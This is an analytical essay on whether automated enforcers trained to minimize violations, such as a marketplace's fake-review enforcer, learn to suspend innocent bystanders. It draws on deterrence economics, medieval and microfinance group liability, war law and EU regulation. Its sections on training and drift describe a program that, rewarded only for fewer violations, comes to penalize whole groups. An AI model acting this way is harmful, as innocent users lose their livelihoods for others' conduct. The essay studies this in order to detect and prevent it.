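# Whether automated enforcers trained to reduce violations come to punish whole groups

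## Automated enforcers, deterrence and penalties on groups

An automated enforcer is a system that watches for signs of rule-breaking and imposes penalties without a person deciding each case. Most of the theory about how penalties change behavior comes from economists who had enforcers such as police forces and tax offices in mind.

Suppose an online marketplace forbids sellers to post fake reviews. Its enforcer receives buyers' complaints, the timing and wording of reviews, and each account's technical traces, such as its network address or the bank account that receives its payouts. This evidence often shows that someone broke the rule but not who did. For example, a burst of fake reviews might come from a network address that twelve sellers share because they rent desks in the same warehouse. The enforcer can do nothing, send a warning, suspend an account for a month or close it permanently.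 Every week, the operator scores the enforcer only on the number of fake reviews on the site, and a lower number is better. A violation-minimizing enforcer is one whose training reward or performance target is a low number of violations.

If one seller wrote the reviews, the other eleven are bystanders, people the enforcer could penalize although they did not break the rule. Tracing the violation to the person who committed it (attribution) takes time and data and may fail. Suspending all twelve accounts requires neither and is sure to reach the culprit. The weekly score reflects the fake reviews that stop but not the eleven lost livelihoods. Collective punishment is, roughly, a penalty on a person for what another member of their group did, without evidence that this person broke a rule or failed in a duty.

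### Becker's deterrence condition

The standard account of why penalties reduce offenses comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, dispensed with special theories of the criminal mind. A person offends, on this account, if the expected utility of the offense exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. That expected utility is

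p × U(Y − s) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is what the offense brings in, s is the penalty expressed in money, p is the probability that the penalty follows, and U converts money into utility for that person. For someone indifferent to risk the expression comes down to Y − ps. Write b for the amount by which Y beats the person's best alternative, and the condition is short:

a person offends if b > p × s.

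Deterrence is the reduction in violations that comes from people expecting a penalty. Suppose a batch of fake reviews is worth 30 to a seller, a month's suspension costs 100 in lost sales, and the enforcer traces 20% of batches. The expected penalty is only 20, so the seller posts the reviews. The enforcer can deter this seller by raising the chance of tracing a batch above 30% or the penalty above 150.

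For a risk-neutral person, a ten percent rise in the probability of punishment deters as much as a ten percent rise in its severity. Becker showed that probability matters more for people who like risk, and cited estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich, from US state data on seven felonies, in which probability usually had the larger effect. These are correlations from the 1960s and therefore limited evidence, but they agree with judges' long-held belief that certainty of punishment deters more than severity.

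If offenders are risk-neutral, deterrence depends only on ps, the probability of a penalty times its size, so a government can save money on police by catching very few offenders and punishing them very severely. Most enforcers can do this only to a limited extent because they have a penalty cap, the largest penalty they can impose on one person. For the marketplace, the cap is closing a seller's account. Once s has reached the cap, an enforcer can raise only p, either by improving attribution or by penalizing everybody who might have committed the offense. Penalizing everybody brings the offender's own probability of a penalty close to 1. Dillbary and Miceli (2023) model this approach in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* and find that enforcers resort to some group punishment when the sanction has a ceiling. But the threat of a penalty deters people only to the extent that offending changes what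 happens to them, so a seller who expects to be suspended anyway for a neighbor's reviews has less reason to behave.

Penalties also have an exclusion effect, which does not depend on expectations because people who are suspended or removed cannot commit violations. Becker noted that a shift from fines to prison lowers the number of offenses at least for a time, because people cannot commit them while in prison. Similarly, a closed account cannot post fake reviews, whether or not its owner would have posted any.

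How an enforcer sets the probability and severity of punishment depends on what it is trying to minimize. Becker observed that if deterrence were the only aim, a government could raise the probability of conviction close to 1, set punishments above the gain from crime, and reduce offenses almost at will. He rejected that aim as too narrow. He proposed minimizing total social loss, which is the sum of the net damage from offenses, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishments. An enforcer that minimizes violations counts offenses but leaves out the other two costs, so it is close to the deterrence-only case that Becker rejected.

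Even Becker's fuller calculation leaves out harm to bystanders, because in his model only convicted offenders are punished and every convicted person is guilty. Later economists, including Polinsky and Shavell, added false convictions as errors that weaken deterrence. Dillbary and Miceli went further and treated the number of people punished for one offense as something the enforcer chooses, along with the probability and severity of punishment. They object that police and courts already practice group punishment while ignoring or discounting the harm to people in the group, and they say plainly that they are not recommending it.

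### Training a rule and designing one

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions followed by more reward over time become more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions from observations is called a policy. For the marketplace, the reward in week t could be −V(t), where V(t) is the number of fake reviews that week. Suppose that early in training the program happens to suspend every account at some addresses and only one account at others, and that fewer fake reviews follow the whole-address suspensions. The algorithm will then make whole-address suspensions more frequent, even if the program has no concept of guilt or of a group.

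In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn at once in a shared environment, so the best strategy for each depends on what the others have learned so far. A developer might train an enforcer this way against simulated sellers who learn to give up fake reviews when these stop being profitable. If the sellers' behavior is fixed instead, threats cannot deter them, and any fall in violations during training must come from the exclusion effect.

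In mechanism design, a branch of economics, the designer first chooses an outcome, then looks for rules under which self-interested people who know things the designer does not will bring it about. The method is often applied to lending to the poor, where a bank cannot easily tell a reliable borrower from an unreliable one, but the neighbors often can. *Microfinance and Mechanism Design* (2010) analyzes the contracts a lender can write in this situation, in particular joint liability, where borrowers answer for one another's loans, and cross-reporting, where they report on one another to the lender. Both rules let the lender benefit from what borrowers know about one another. A designer who adopts either rule has a reason to expect it to work before anyone signs a loan, whereas reinforcement learning provides only a policy that earned a high reward in training.

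### Frankpledge and Grameen Bank

Group liability is much older than either field. In medieval England, a system called frankpledge, on record from the early twelfth century, placed most men over twelve in groups called tithings, often of ten. A tithing had to produce any member suspected of a crime. If he did not appear, the court could fine all its members.

Dillbary and Miceli describe frankpledge as cheap enforcement for a country with hardly any police or prisons, and its troubles fit Becker's condition rather well. In one version each member put down a deposit, which he lost if the tithing failed to hand over the offender. Many members were poor, which capped the penalty at a small deposit that could deter only crimes of small value. Some places got around this cap by naming one or two well-off men as chief pledges, who paid when the others could not and so had good reason to use their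 influence. Elsewhere the group was fined a lump sum, so each man paid less in a larger group. In 1285 Edward I made whole hundreds, the subdivisions of a county, answerable for robberies when they failed to produce the robbers. The historian William Alfred Morris, whom Dillbary and Miceli quote, thought the older fine on tithings was by then too light to make a community chase a fugitive neighbor, with whom it often sympathized. A century earlier that fine, half a mark, had been so heavy that sheriffs sometimes waited a year or more to collect it.

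Economists' standard modern example is Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which grew out of a project that the economist Muhammad Yunus began in 1976 and which lends small sums, without collateral, to poor people in groups of five. In the usual account, which Dillbary and Miceli repeat, each borrower must pay if one of the other four defaults. The bank denies this. *Guidelines for Establishing and Operating Grameen-style Microcredit Programs* (Alam and Getubig, 2010) quotes its statement that there is "no form of joint liability" and that only the individual borrower is responsible for repayment. But the manual also recommends a culture of "peer support and pressure", and it credits a flexible loan that the bank introduced in the early 2000s with easing the pressure on members to support someone in default, so members had evidently been under such pressure whatever the formal rule. Grameen is best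 taken as an example of lending that relies on the group, with the legal liability in dispute.

Some good evidence suggests that group liability itself may contribute little to repayment. *Group versus Individual Liability* reports two randomized trials with microcredit groups in the Philippines. One removed group liability from existing groups, and the other randomly assigned villages to group or individual liability. Weekly group meetings continued in both trials. Default did not rise without group liability, in either the short run or the long run. For these borrowers, at least, the lender could drop the threat to innocent members without reducing repayment.

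Both systems also depended on people who knew each other. According to Alam and Getubig, the five members of a Grameen group must choose one another, live in the same community, have confidence in one another, and train together for at least seven days before the first loan. Such people can notice trouble early and do something about it. The twelve sellers in the warehouse share a network connection, but they did not choose one another, may never have spoken, and cannot see what the others post. A penalty on all twelve could still reach the culprit and remove accounts from the site, but it would lack the mutual monitoring that advocates usually cite in favor of group liability.

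### The question

Under which objective, information and powers does a violation-minimizing enforcer learn to penalize bystanders?

An enforcer's objective is whatever its reward or target counts. Miceli (2013), in *Collective Responsibility*, models an enforcer that weighs the gains from punishing the true offender against the costs of detection and punishment, including the cost of punishing innocent people, "if any". That qualifier matters here because the marketplace's weekly score gives wrongful penalties no weight. If the objective instead treated one penalized bystander as being as bad as three violations, suspending the eleven innocent sellers would have to prevent more than 33 fake reviews to be worthwhile, and an enforcer trained on that objective might leave most of them alone.

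How precisely an enforcer can attribute a violation depends on its information. Miceli defines the target group as the smallest group that is certain to contain the offender. For the marketplace that is twelve people, and a log of which device posted each review might cut it to two. The enforcer's powers include the penalty cap and the list of actions it can take. If the developer provides a command that suspends every account at an address but none that opens an investigation, training cannot produce an enforcer that investigates who was responsible, however good the objective, because training can only find the best policy among the available actions.

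A designer can also impose a group penalty deliberately. Edward I did so by statute, and a marketplace does so if its managers write a rule that closes all accounts at an address after three violations. Such a rule may be harsh or foolish, but somebody decided on it, and the people it affects can read it and argue with whoever wrote it. Dillbary and Miceli argue that human enforcers often choose to punish the innocent, even though the law calls such punishment an error.

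A trained enforcer can come to punish groups even if nobody chose that. A marketplace's developers might ask it only to reduce fake reviews, and its hundreds of inputs might include the number of recent violations at each account's address. If fake reviews tend to be fewer in the week after it suspends accounts with high numbers, training makes such suspensions more likely, and sellers begin to lose their accounts because of what other people did. Drift is a shift, during training or use, toward penalties that depend on other people's conduct, when nobody asked for that shift. The marketplace's written rules would stay the same and would not mention neighbors. Suspension records could show the drift if the operator kept them and somebody compared the sellers who lost their accounts with the sellers who had posted the fake reviews.

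## Deciding what counts as collective punishment

An operator who checks suspension records for drift has to tell collective punishment apart from other bad penalties, such as a plain mistake or a punishment that is too harsh. Lawyers have found this difficult. Serralvo (2022), in *Concomitant Prohibitions*, notes that the treaties banning collective punishment in war never define it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which publishes the standard commentaries on those treaties, borrowed its definition from a law dictionary, which defines it as a penalty on a group "without regard to individual responsibility for the conduct giving rise to the penalty". That definition works well enough for a human punisher, but nobody can look inside a trained program and find what it took into account, so a test for automated enforcers has to rely on the program's inputs and outputs.

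### The test

A person's penalty is collective punishment if it depends on what another member of the group did and there is no evidence that the person failed in a duty. The penalty depends on the other member if it would change when that member's conduct changed but the person's own conduct, and the evidence about it, stayed the same.

In symbols, let x be the person's own conduct, e the evidence about it, z the conduct of another member, and S(x, e, z) the penalty the person can expect. The penalty depends on the other member if

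S(x, e, z) ≠ S(x, e, z′)

for some other conduct z′ that this member might have chosen.

Suppose one of the twelve sellers in the warehouse sells lamps and has never posted a fake review. If a neighbor posts thirty fake reviews in a week, the enforcer suspends all twelve accounts. If the neighbor posts none, it suspends nobody. The lamp seller does the same thing in both cases, so her suspension is collective punishment. The neighbor's suspension is ordinary punishment because it depends on the neighbor's own reviews. A single order can therefore be collective punishment for eleven sellers and a deserved penalty for the twelfth.

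"Penalty" should be defined broadly here. In October 2025 the ICRC published a new Commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention after five years of work, which Henckaerts describes in *Protecting civilians in good faith* (2025). According to Just Security's *Closing Loopholes Across Time* (2026), the Commentary extends the ban on collective punishment to sanctions and harassment of any sort, including administrative measures. A measure can count even if it does little harm or would be lawful on its own, such as withdrawing permits that the authorities never had to grant. On a marketplace, the equivalents are a lower place in search results, a delayed payout or a lost "trusted seller" badge. If an operator counted only suspensions, an enforcer could hide all twelve sellers from buyers and the operator would record no collective punishment.

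For this test, evidence about a person means information that separates that person from the other members of the group. A log showing which device posted each fake review would qualify, but the shared address would not, because it applies equally to all twelve members. In a looser sense, the reviews are evidence against the lamp seller because they came from an address she uses. With twelve equally likely culprits, they put the chance that she is responsible at one in twelve, or about 8%. But if that counted as evidence about her conduct, any change in the neighbor's conduct would change the evidence too, and every group penalty would pass as an individual penalty with weak proof.

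### Six cases

| Case | Does the penalty change when only another person's conduct changes? | Is it collective punishment? |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer suspends all twelve accounts at an address | Yes | Yes, for the eleven bystanders |
| The enforcer suspends one of the twelve at random | The risk of a penalty changes | Yes, for every bystander in the draw |
| The enforcer bans a seller for a link to an offender | Yes | Yes, unless the link is evidence about the seller's own conduct |
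| The enforcer treats all sellers from one country more strictly | No, if the stricter treatment is fixed | No, but it is discrimination |
| The enforcer misreads a seller's own honest review as fake | No | No, it is a false positive |
| The enforcer penalizes an agency owner for an employee's fake reviews | Yes | No, if evidence shows that the owner neglected a duty to supervise |

Dillbary and Miceli describe two cases in which prosecutors made opposite choices about punishing a group for what some of its members did. During protests at the US presidential inauguration on January 20, 2017, police arrested more than 200 people, including journalists, medics and legal observers. Prosecutors tried to hold dozens of them responsible for damage, such as smashed shop windows, that only a handful had done. After a series of acquittals and mistrials, they had dropped all remaining charges by 2018,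 but by then the prosecutions had cost the defendants a lot of money and caused them great distress. In the other case, a 1999 rape in Michigan, DNA evidence pointed to identical twins but could not show which was guilty. Both remained free. Punishing both would have been collective punishment of the innocent twin, even though each had an even chance of being the attacker.

An enforcer may punish a group by penalizing one member at random. If a month's suspension costs a seller 100 and the enforcer picks one of the twelve accounts at random, the lamp seller's expected loss from her neighbor's reviews is 100/12, or about 8. Most of the time she loses nothing, so an auditor who compared only actual suspensions could easily miss such a rule. The test therefore uses expected penalties. In Dillbary and Miceli's model, a lottery is the best policy for deterrence if punishment costs nothing and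 the enforcer ignores harm to the innocent. The enforcer makes no effort to find the offender and penalizes a random member of the group, with a penalty large enough to make up for the low odds.

**A ban for association.** An enforcer might ban the lamp seller because she shares a network address with an offender, once bought stock from one, or belongs to the same trade forum. If the ban would disappear had the other person behaved, it is collective punishment, unless the link is evidence about her own conduct. (Bans of this kind on real platforms come up later, with the Dutch childcare benefits case.)

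**Profiling by group membership.** Suppose the enforcer suspends sellers from one country after one complaint and everybody else after three. The threshold doesn't change when another seller from that country behaves better or worse, so this does not count as collective punishment under the test. A designer can detect the profiling by changing the seller's country while keeping everybody's conduct the same. Dillbary and Miceli define collective punishment more broadly, to include profiling, police checkpoints and mass searches, because all of these burden many innocent people to catch a few offenders. That definition suits economists who want to add up the harm to innocent people. The narrower one is more useful to a designer because the two problems need different repairs. Deleting nationality from the inputs would end the profiling but would not change a rule about neighbors.

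Profiling turns into collective punishment when the profile changes with the group's behavior. If the program recalculates each country's threshold every week from its sellers' violations, one seller's fake reviews bring other sellers from that country closer to suspension. Such a rule is both discriminatory and collective, and can easily arise through drift.

Discord's mistaken bans in July 2026 are a large example of ordinary false positives. The chat platform, which has more than 200 million monthly users, uses software that compares uploaded images with known harmful material. The software had wrongly matched harmless pictures, including chessboards and Minecraft inventory screens. According to the company, quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), the system should have paused the user's uploads while a staff member checked the match, but a bug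 issued bans instead and then kept the system from lifting them. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports one user's claim that the system had flagged a Minecraft screenshot as child sexual abuse material.

Discord put the number of mistakenly banned accounts at around 8,200 since May, "plus the 200 more" from a single weekend. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, gave about 8,000 plus about 200, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. The company said it had restored every account, but other users disputed this in a note attached to its post.

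None of these bans was collective punishment, because each person was banned over an image they had uploaded themselves. The chess player's ban would still stand if everybody else on Discord had uploaded different pictures that day, but there would probably have been no ban if the chess player had uploaded a photograph of a cat. The same fault affected more than 8,000 people, and fixing it requires better matching and a review step that works. The number of people harmed doesn't determine whether a punishment is collective, since a penalty on a single bystander can be. If Discord had also banned everybody in the chat group where a chessboard appeared, those further bans would have been collective punishment on top of a false positive.

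**Supervisor liability.** Suppose a small agency manages shop accounts for its clients, and an employee whom the owner agreed to supervise posts fake reviews. The owner would not be penalized without the reviews, but whether the penalty is collective punishment depends on what the owner did. If the owner ignored three warnings from the marketplace, the penalty is for the owner's own neglect. If the owner trained the employee, checked drafts and withdrew access on the day of the first complaint, the penalty is collective punishment, because it isn't based on anything the owner did wrong. An enforcer whose inputs contain only the employee's violations will treat both owners alike, so it needs some record of supervision to tell them apart.

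### When association is real evidence

Links between accounts are often the best evidence an enforcer has. People who lose an account for fake reviews open another under a different name, and a shared bank account or device may be the only sign that both belong to the same person. An operator who forbade the use of such links would mostly protect repeat offenders.

Suppose the enforcer has identified offenders at many addresses, and 2,000 other accounts share those addresses. The offenders opened 100 of these as second accounts, and the other 1,900 belong to other people. An account that shares an offender's address therefore has a 5% chance of being the offender's own. Suppose also that 80 of the 100 second accounts pay into the offender's bank account, as do 19 of the other 1,900, mostly those of spouses and business partners. An account that shares both the address and the bank account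 then has an 80 in 99 chance, or about 81%, of being the offender's own. The shared bank account distinguishes an account from others at the same address, so it counts as evidence about the person who holds that account.

If the enforcer suspends all 99, it wrongs 19 people. Whether this is mistaken identity or collective punishment depends on how the enforcer responds to correction. One can test this by giving it proof that a suspended account belongs to a different person, perhaps an identity document and separate stock records, while leaving the shared bank account in place. If the enforcer lifts the suspension, it had mistaken one person for another. If the suspension continues, the enforcer is penalizing the shared bank account itself, and one spouse is losing a business for what the other did.

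Other links predict misconduct without identifying who will commit it. Sellers who work beside an offender may pick up the habit. Suppose that 4% of them post fake reviews in the following month, against 2% of sellers elsewhere. The association is real, but if a rule suspended all these neighbors, 96 of every 100 people suspended would not have broken the rule. The figure also doesn't distinguish the lamp seller from the people at the other desks. An enforcer can reasonably use it to decide whose reviews to examine more closely, and wait for evidence about the individual before imposing a penalty. Dillbary and Miceli would object that searches burden the innocent too. A check of server logs that the seller never notices is a small burden, but freezing her payouts until she sends in documents is in effect a penalty.

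The test has a drawback when nearly everybody in a group is guilty. Suppose the enforcer knows that eleven of the twelve sellers in the warehouse posted fake reviews, but not which one didn't. Suspending all twelve is right in eleven cases out of twelve, or 92%, which is more accurate than acting on a shared bank account. Yet under the test, the innocent seller's suspension counts as collective punishment, while the 19 mistakes over bank accounts count as ordinary errors. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful penalties will find that perverse. The reason to accept it is that nothing the innocent seller did could have prevented her suspension. Accuracy needs a separate measure, and a system can fail on that measure or on the test for collective punishment.

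### The ban in the law of war

The clearest legal rule is Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, the treaty on civilians in wartime (*Convention (IV) relative to the Protection of Civilian Persons*, 1949, United Nations Treaty Series). It forbids punishing a protected person "for an offence he or she has not personally committed", and its next sentence bans collective penalties.

The Convention applies mainly to war between states and to occupation (Article 2), and it defines protected persons as people in the hands of a warring or occupying power of which they are not nationals (Article 4). The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Collective punishment* lists similar bans in the Third Geneva Convention, for prisoners of war, and in the two Additional Protocols of 1977, which extend the protection to other people caught up in armed conflict. But these all belong to the law of war,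 and Serralvo notes that no other branch of international law bans collective punishment by name. Article 33 therefore does not bind an online marketplace, or a tax office dealing with its own citizens in peacetime.

The law on collective punishment is still useful to a designer, because lawyers have spent decades examining excuses that an automated enforcer's operator might also offer. The most important is deterrence. Serralvo explains that the ban is absolute, so an occupying power cannot defend a collective penalty by showing that it prevents attacks. The states that met in 1949 knew that the ban would make it harder for occupying powers to protect themselves, and they had seen Nazi Germany use collective punishment to suppress resistance. By that standard, a fall in fake reviews could not justify suspending the eleven innocent sellers.

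Governments have tried to get around the ban by calling a measure something else. Israel has argued for decades, usually with its Supreme Court's agreement, that demolishing the homes of militants or their families is a deterrent and not a punishment. Serralvo quotes Mishael Cheshin, a justice of that court, who objected that demolishing an attacker's apartment punishes a woman and her children who have done no wrong. Serralvo argues that almost every punishment is meant to deter, so a measure intended to deter can still be a punishment. A measure counts as collective punishment if punishing the group is one of its purposes, and punishing includes putting pressure on the group.

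Purpose also separates collective punishment from the side effects of security measures such as curfews. According to Just Security, the new ICRC Commentary calls purpose the "decisive criterion" and looks for it in officials' statements, in the circumstances, and in whether a measure continued after its security reason had gone. This legal definition fits a trained enforcer badly, because the marketplace's developers had no purpose of punishing anyone for a neighbor's conduct, and it is doubtful that the program has purposes in the legal sense. Testing how penalties respond to other people's conduct avoids this problem. The Just Security essay moves partly in this direction by proposing to presume an intention to punish collectively when a measure does far more harm than its stated security reason could warrant.

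### Peacetime rules in the European Union

In peacetime, protection comes from more general rules. The best known is the presumption of innocence, which human rights treaties guarantee to anyone charged with a criminal offence. Serralvo links it to the ban on collective punishment but adds that the ban is much broader because it also covers administrative sanctions. The presumption's narrower reach matters for automated enforcers because a marketplace that closes an account under its terms of service is not bringing a criminal charge.

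For online platforms, the more relevant law is the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which has applied in full since February 2024. Its Article 23 requires all but small platforms to warn users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and then to suspend them for a reasonable period. The platform must assess each case individually. The relevant facts include how many illegal items the user posted, what share of the user's posts were illegal, how serious they were and, where the platform can tell, what the user intended. These facts all concern the user's own conduct, so a program that suspended sellers under this article because of a neighbor's record would not be making the required assessment.

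Article 17 of the same act covers restrictions that a platform imposes because a user's content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The platform must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on, any use of automated means, and the legal or contractual ground. This requirement helps bystanders like the lamp seller, who posted nothing that an honest statement could cite. But Article 17 concerns restrictions based on information that the user provided, so an operator could argue that it doesn't cover a suspension for somebody else's reviews. A designer who wants bystanders to find out why they lost their accounts should give reasons for every penalty, even if the article doesn't require it.

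Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. Losing one's livelihood on a marketplace plausibly qualifies. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The lamp seller could use these rights to show that she and her neighbor are different people. They would not help her against a manager who reviewed the case, agreed that she was innocent and suspended her anyway, because Article 22 does not restrict the grounds on which a human may decide. In October 2026 the member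 states agreed on a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but talks between the EU institutions are still to come.

The EU's AI Act restricts the grounds for penalties, though only for certain uses. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned two practices that come close to collective punishment. One is social scoring, in which a system rates people or groups over time by their social behavior or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior. An enforcer that lowered a seller's trust score because of her neighbors' reviews, and then closed her account, might well fall under the second condition, since nothing she did would justify the closure. The other is predicting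 whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The act's preamble cites the presumption of innocence and says people should be judged on what they actually did. It lists nationality, place of residence and type of car among the traits that are not enough.

The word "solely" greatly narrows the ban on crime prediction. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. An operator could also combine a neighborhood's crime rate with one weak fact about the person and claim that the system no longer relied solely on profiling, even though the crime rate still determined most outcomes. The counterfactual test would identify such a system because it measures how much the penalty changes with other people's conduct.

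### Group liability that the law permits

The law also routinely makes people pay for the conduct of others. Under vicarious liability, an employer must compensate anyone whom an employee wrongfully injures in the course of work, even if the employer was careful. A surety promises to repay a lender if the borrower does not, or to pay a court if an accused person fails to appear. When a company is fined for what its managers did, the cost falls on shareholders who may have known nothing about it. In each case one person's loss depends on another person's conduct, often with no evidence that the person who bears the loss failed in any duty.

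They differ from collective punishment mainly in that the person who pays took on the responsibility beforehand. An employer chooses the employee, directs the work and profits from it. A surety signs for a particular person and usually for a stated sum. The Hague Regulations of 1907, which Serralvo quotes, forbid general penalties on a population for acts of individuals for which it "cannot be regarded as jointly and severally responsible", and so leave room for cases in which people do share responsibility. Criminal law similarly allows a court to convict everyone who conspired to commit a robbery, as long as it determines each person's responsibility separately.

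The kind of loss also matters. An employer under vicarious liability compensates a victim and a surety covers a debt, but neither is declared an offender or barred from trade. Corporate fines are harder to defend because they are meant as punishment. The usual defense is that the company is the offender, since its managers acted for it, and that shareholders chose to invest and can lose no more than they put in. Employees who lose their jobs after a large fine did not agree to those terms, and for them the difference from collective punishment is fairly small.

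An operator could try to exploit this by inventing a duty. The marketplace might add a line to its terms making every seller answerable for all reviews from their network address. The lamp seller would accept the terms like everyone else, and the enforcer could then record her suspension as a penalty for a failed duty, even though she has no control over her neighbors' reviews. The agency owner, who hires staff, reads their drafts and can withdraw their access, does have that control. For the test, a duty should count only if the person had a real choice about accepting it and the means to carry it out. A borrower who picks the other four members of a lending group, knowing that each may have to cover the others' debts, comes much closer to meeting that condition than a medieval villager whom the law placed in a tithing, though the villager could at least keep an eye on his neighbors.

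## Working out when a group penalty lowers violations: one hidden offender

Unlike villagers in a tithing, people near a violation usually have no influence over the person who committed it, so a penalty on everyone there can lower violations only by reaching the offender. Economists have built two formal models of this situation, both with a single offender who hides among innocent people and an enforcer who can look for the offender or penalize a group.

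### The size of the punished group

The model by Dillbary and Miceli, in which the enforcer also chooses how many people to punish, needs seven quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | The smallest group that is certain to contain the offender |
| n | The number of people the enforcer punishes |
| s | The penalty on each of them, in money |
| M | The penalty cap, which s cannot exceed |
| e | Spending on identifying the offender |
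| p(e, n) | The chance that the n people include the offender |
| h | The harm from the offense |

An enforcer that spends nothing must pick its n people at random, so its chance of including the offender is p(0, n) = n/N. Spending raises this chance because the enforcer can rule out the least likely suspects first. If it punishes all N people, it is certain to reach the offender no matter how little it spends. Each extra dollar, and each extra person, adds less to p than the one before.

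In Becker's model, a 90% probability of punishment means that one offender in ten escapes and nobody is punished in their place. Here the enforcer always punishes n people, so if n is 1 and p is 90%, an innocent person is punished one time in ten. A rioter facing a ten-year sentence can expect nine years under either system, so the two deter equally well. But the second system also harms innocent people, and if the penalty is prison, society has to pay to imprison them.

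The enforcer in this model maximizes social welfare, which Dillbary and Miceli, following Becker, define to include the offender's gain, b. An offense is therefore a net benefit if the offender gains more than the victim loses. The enforcer aims for an expected penalty, p × s, equal to the harm, h, which deters only offenses where the offender's gain is smaller than the harm. Many economists dislike counting the offender's gain, and few platform operators would accept that a fake review is beneficial if it is profitable enough.

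### Penalties that cost nothing to impose

Proposition 1 covers penalties that cost society nothing to impose, such as fines, when the enforcer also ignores the harm of punishing innocent people. The enforcer then does best by spending nothing on finding the offender. If the cap is at least as large as the harm, any group size gives ideal deterrence as long as n × s = N × h. If the cap is smaller than the harm, ideal deterrence is impossible, and the best policy is to impose the maximum penalty on everybody.

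Because the group is chosen at random, the offender's chance of being in it is n/N. The expected penalty is therefore ns/N, which equals h when ns = Nh. Investigation would raise the offender's chance of being fined, but the enforcer can increase deterrence by the same amount, at no expense to itself, by adding people to the group or raising the fine.

Dillbary and Miceli illustrate this with a protest of 200 people at which someone does $500 of damage. The table gives the smallest group the enforcer can fine under different caps if it does not investigate.

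| Penalty cap | People fined | Fine for each | Offender's chance of paying | Offender's expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 | 1 in 200 | $500 |
| $2,000 | 50 | $2,000 | 1 in 4 | $500 |
| $500 | 200 | $500 | Certain | $500 |
| $400 | 200 | $400 | Certain | $400 |

With a $400 cap, fining everybody still leaves the expected fine $100 below the damage. Identifying the offender would not help, because the offender already pays with certainty. For the $2,000 cap, the article wrongly states that each protester has a 1 in 50 chance of paying. The chance is 1 in 4, because 50 of the 200 people are fined. A 1 in 50 chance would make the expected fine only $40.

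Whenever the expected fine is $500, innocent protesters pay an average total of $99,500, whether the enforcer fines one person, 50 or 200. If the enforcer fines n people, n − p of them are innocent on average, and multiplying that number by the fine gives the total. This is a lot of money to take from innocent people over $500 of damage. But they pay only if somebody does the damage, so a threat that deterred every offense would cost them nothing.

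Dillbary and Miceli give the revocation of a license as another penalty that costs nothing to impose. Revocation is the closest parallel to suspending a seller, which an automated enforcer can do with a single command. But "costing nothing to impose" describes a fine better, because a fine moves money from one person to another, whereas nobody receives the income a suspended seller loses.

In the warehouse example, a lower cap protects each seller from a severe penalty but can expose more bystanders to some penalty. The batch of fake reviews is again worth 30 to a seller, and a month's suspension costs 100. If the enforcer suspends n of the twelve sellers at random, the culprit's expected penalty is 100n/12, which first exceeds 30 when n is 4. If the operator decides that a month is too harsh and limits suspensions to two weeks, at a cost of 50, the enforcer has to suspend eight sellers to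 deter the same batch. With a limit of one week, at a cost of 25, even suspending all twelve would not deter it.

A violation-minimizing enforcer has even more reason to punish widely than the enforcer in the model, which stops once the expected penalty equals the harm, h. Every remaining offense counts against an enforcer scored on violations, however much the offender gained, so it acts as if h were larger than any penalty it could impose. For that case, Proposition 1 prescribes the maximum penalty for everybody. If suspending four sellers already deters every batch, suspending twelve earns the same score, so the objective gives the enforcer no reason to prefer the smaller group. Dillbary and Miceli warn that enforcers whose incentives reward cheap deterrence may be more inclined to punish groups.

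### Penalties that cost something to impose

Prisons are expensive, so an enforcer that imprisons people has a reason to punish fewer of them. According to Proposition 2, when penalties are costly, the best policy either imposes the maximum penalty or punishes only one suspect. *Reformulating Detection in the Economic Model of Crime* (Dillbary and Miceli, 2025) sets out the model formally.

Suppose a day in prison costs the inmate $500 and the state $100. One day for all 200 protesters costs $120,000 in total. By investigating, the enforcer narrows the group to 50 people, with a 50% chance that the offender is among them. The total falls to $30,000, and the offender's expected penalty is half of $500, or $250. (A footnote in the article gives all 200 people this 50% chance, but only the offender faces it. An innocent protester's chance is just under 25%.)

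Next, the enforcer halves the group to 25 and doubles the sentence to two days, which keeps the total at $30,000. Because it drops the least likely suspects first, p falls by less than half, perhaps to 35%, and the expected penalty rises to $350. The enforcer can now spend less on investigation until p falls to 25% and the expected penalty returns to $250, which saves money without losing any deterrence. It can keep shrinking the group and lengthening the sentence until it reaches the cap or has only one suspect left. If the law allowed at most two days in prison, the enforcer would have to stop at 25 people, of whom at least 24 are innocent.

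Even a single suspect may be innocent. If the enforcer kept the total cost and the expected penalty constant as it shrank the group to one person, it would end up imprisoning that person for fifty days on a 1% chance of guilt. It cannot shrink the group any further, and shorter sentences combined with better investigation may lower the total cost. For this reason, the best penalty for a single suspect is often below the maximum, unlike in the standard model.

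Proposition 3 extends the result to fines when wrongful penalties count as harm. Suppose each dollar an innocent person pays counts as a dollar of harm. Fining 50 people $500 each, with a 50% chance of including the offender, takes an average of $24,750 from innocent people. Fining 25 people $1,000 each, with a 25% chance, takes the same amount. The enforcer therefore prefers the smaller group because it requires less investigation, even though it is less likely to contain the offender. Counting wrongful penalties in dollars does not guarantee accuracy, because the enforcer can still replace many small wrongful fines with fewer, larger ones.

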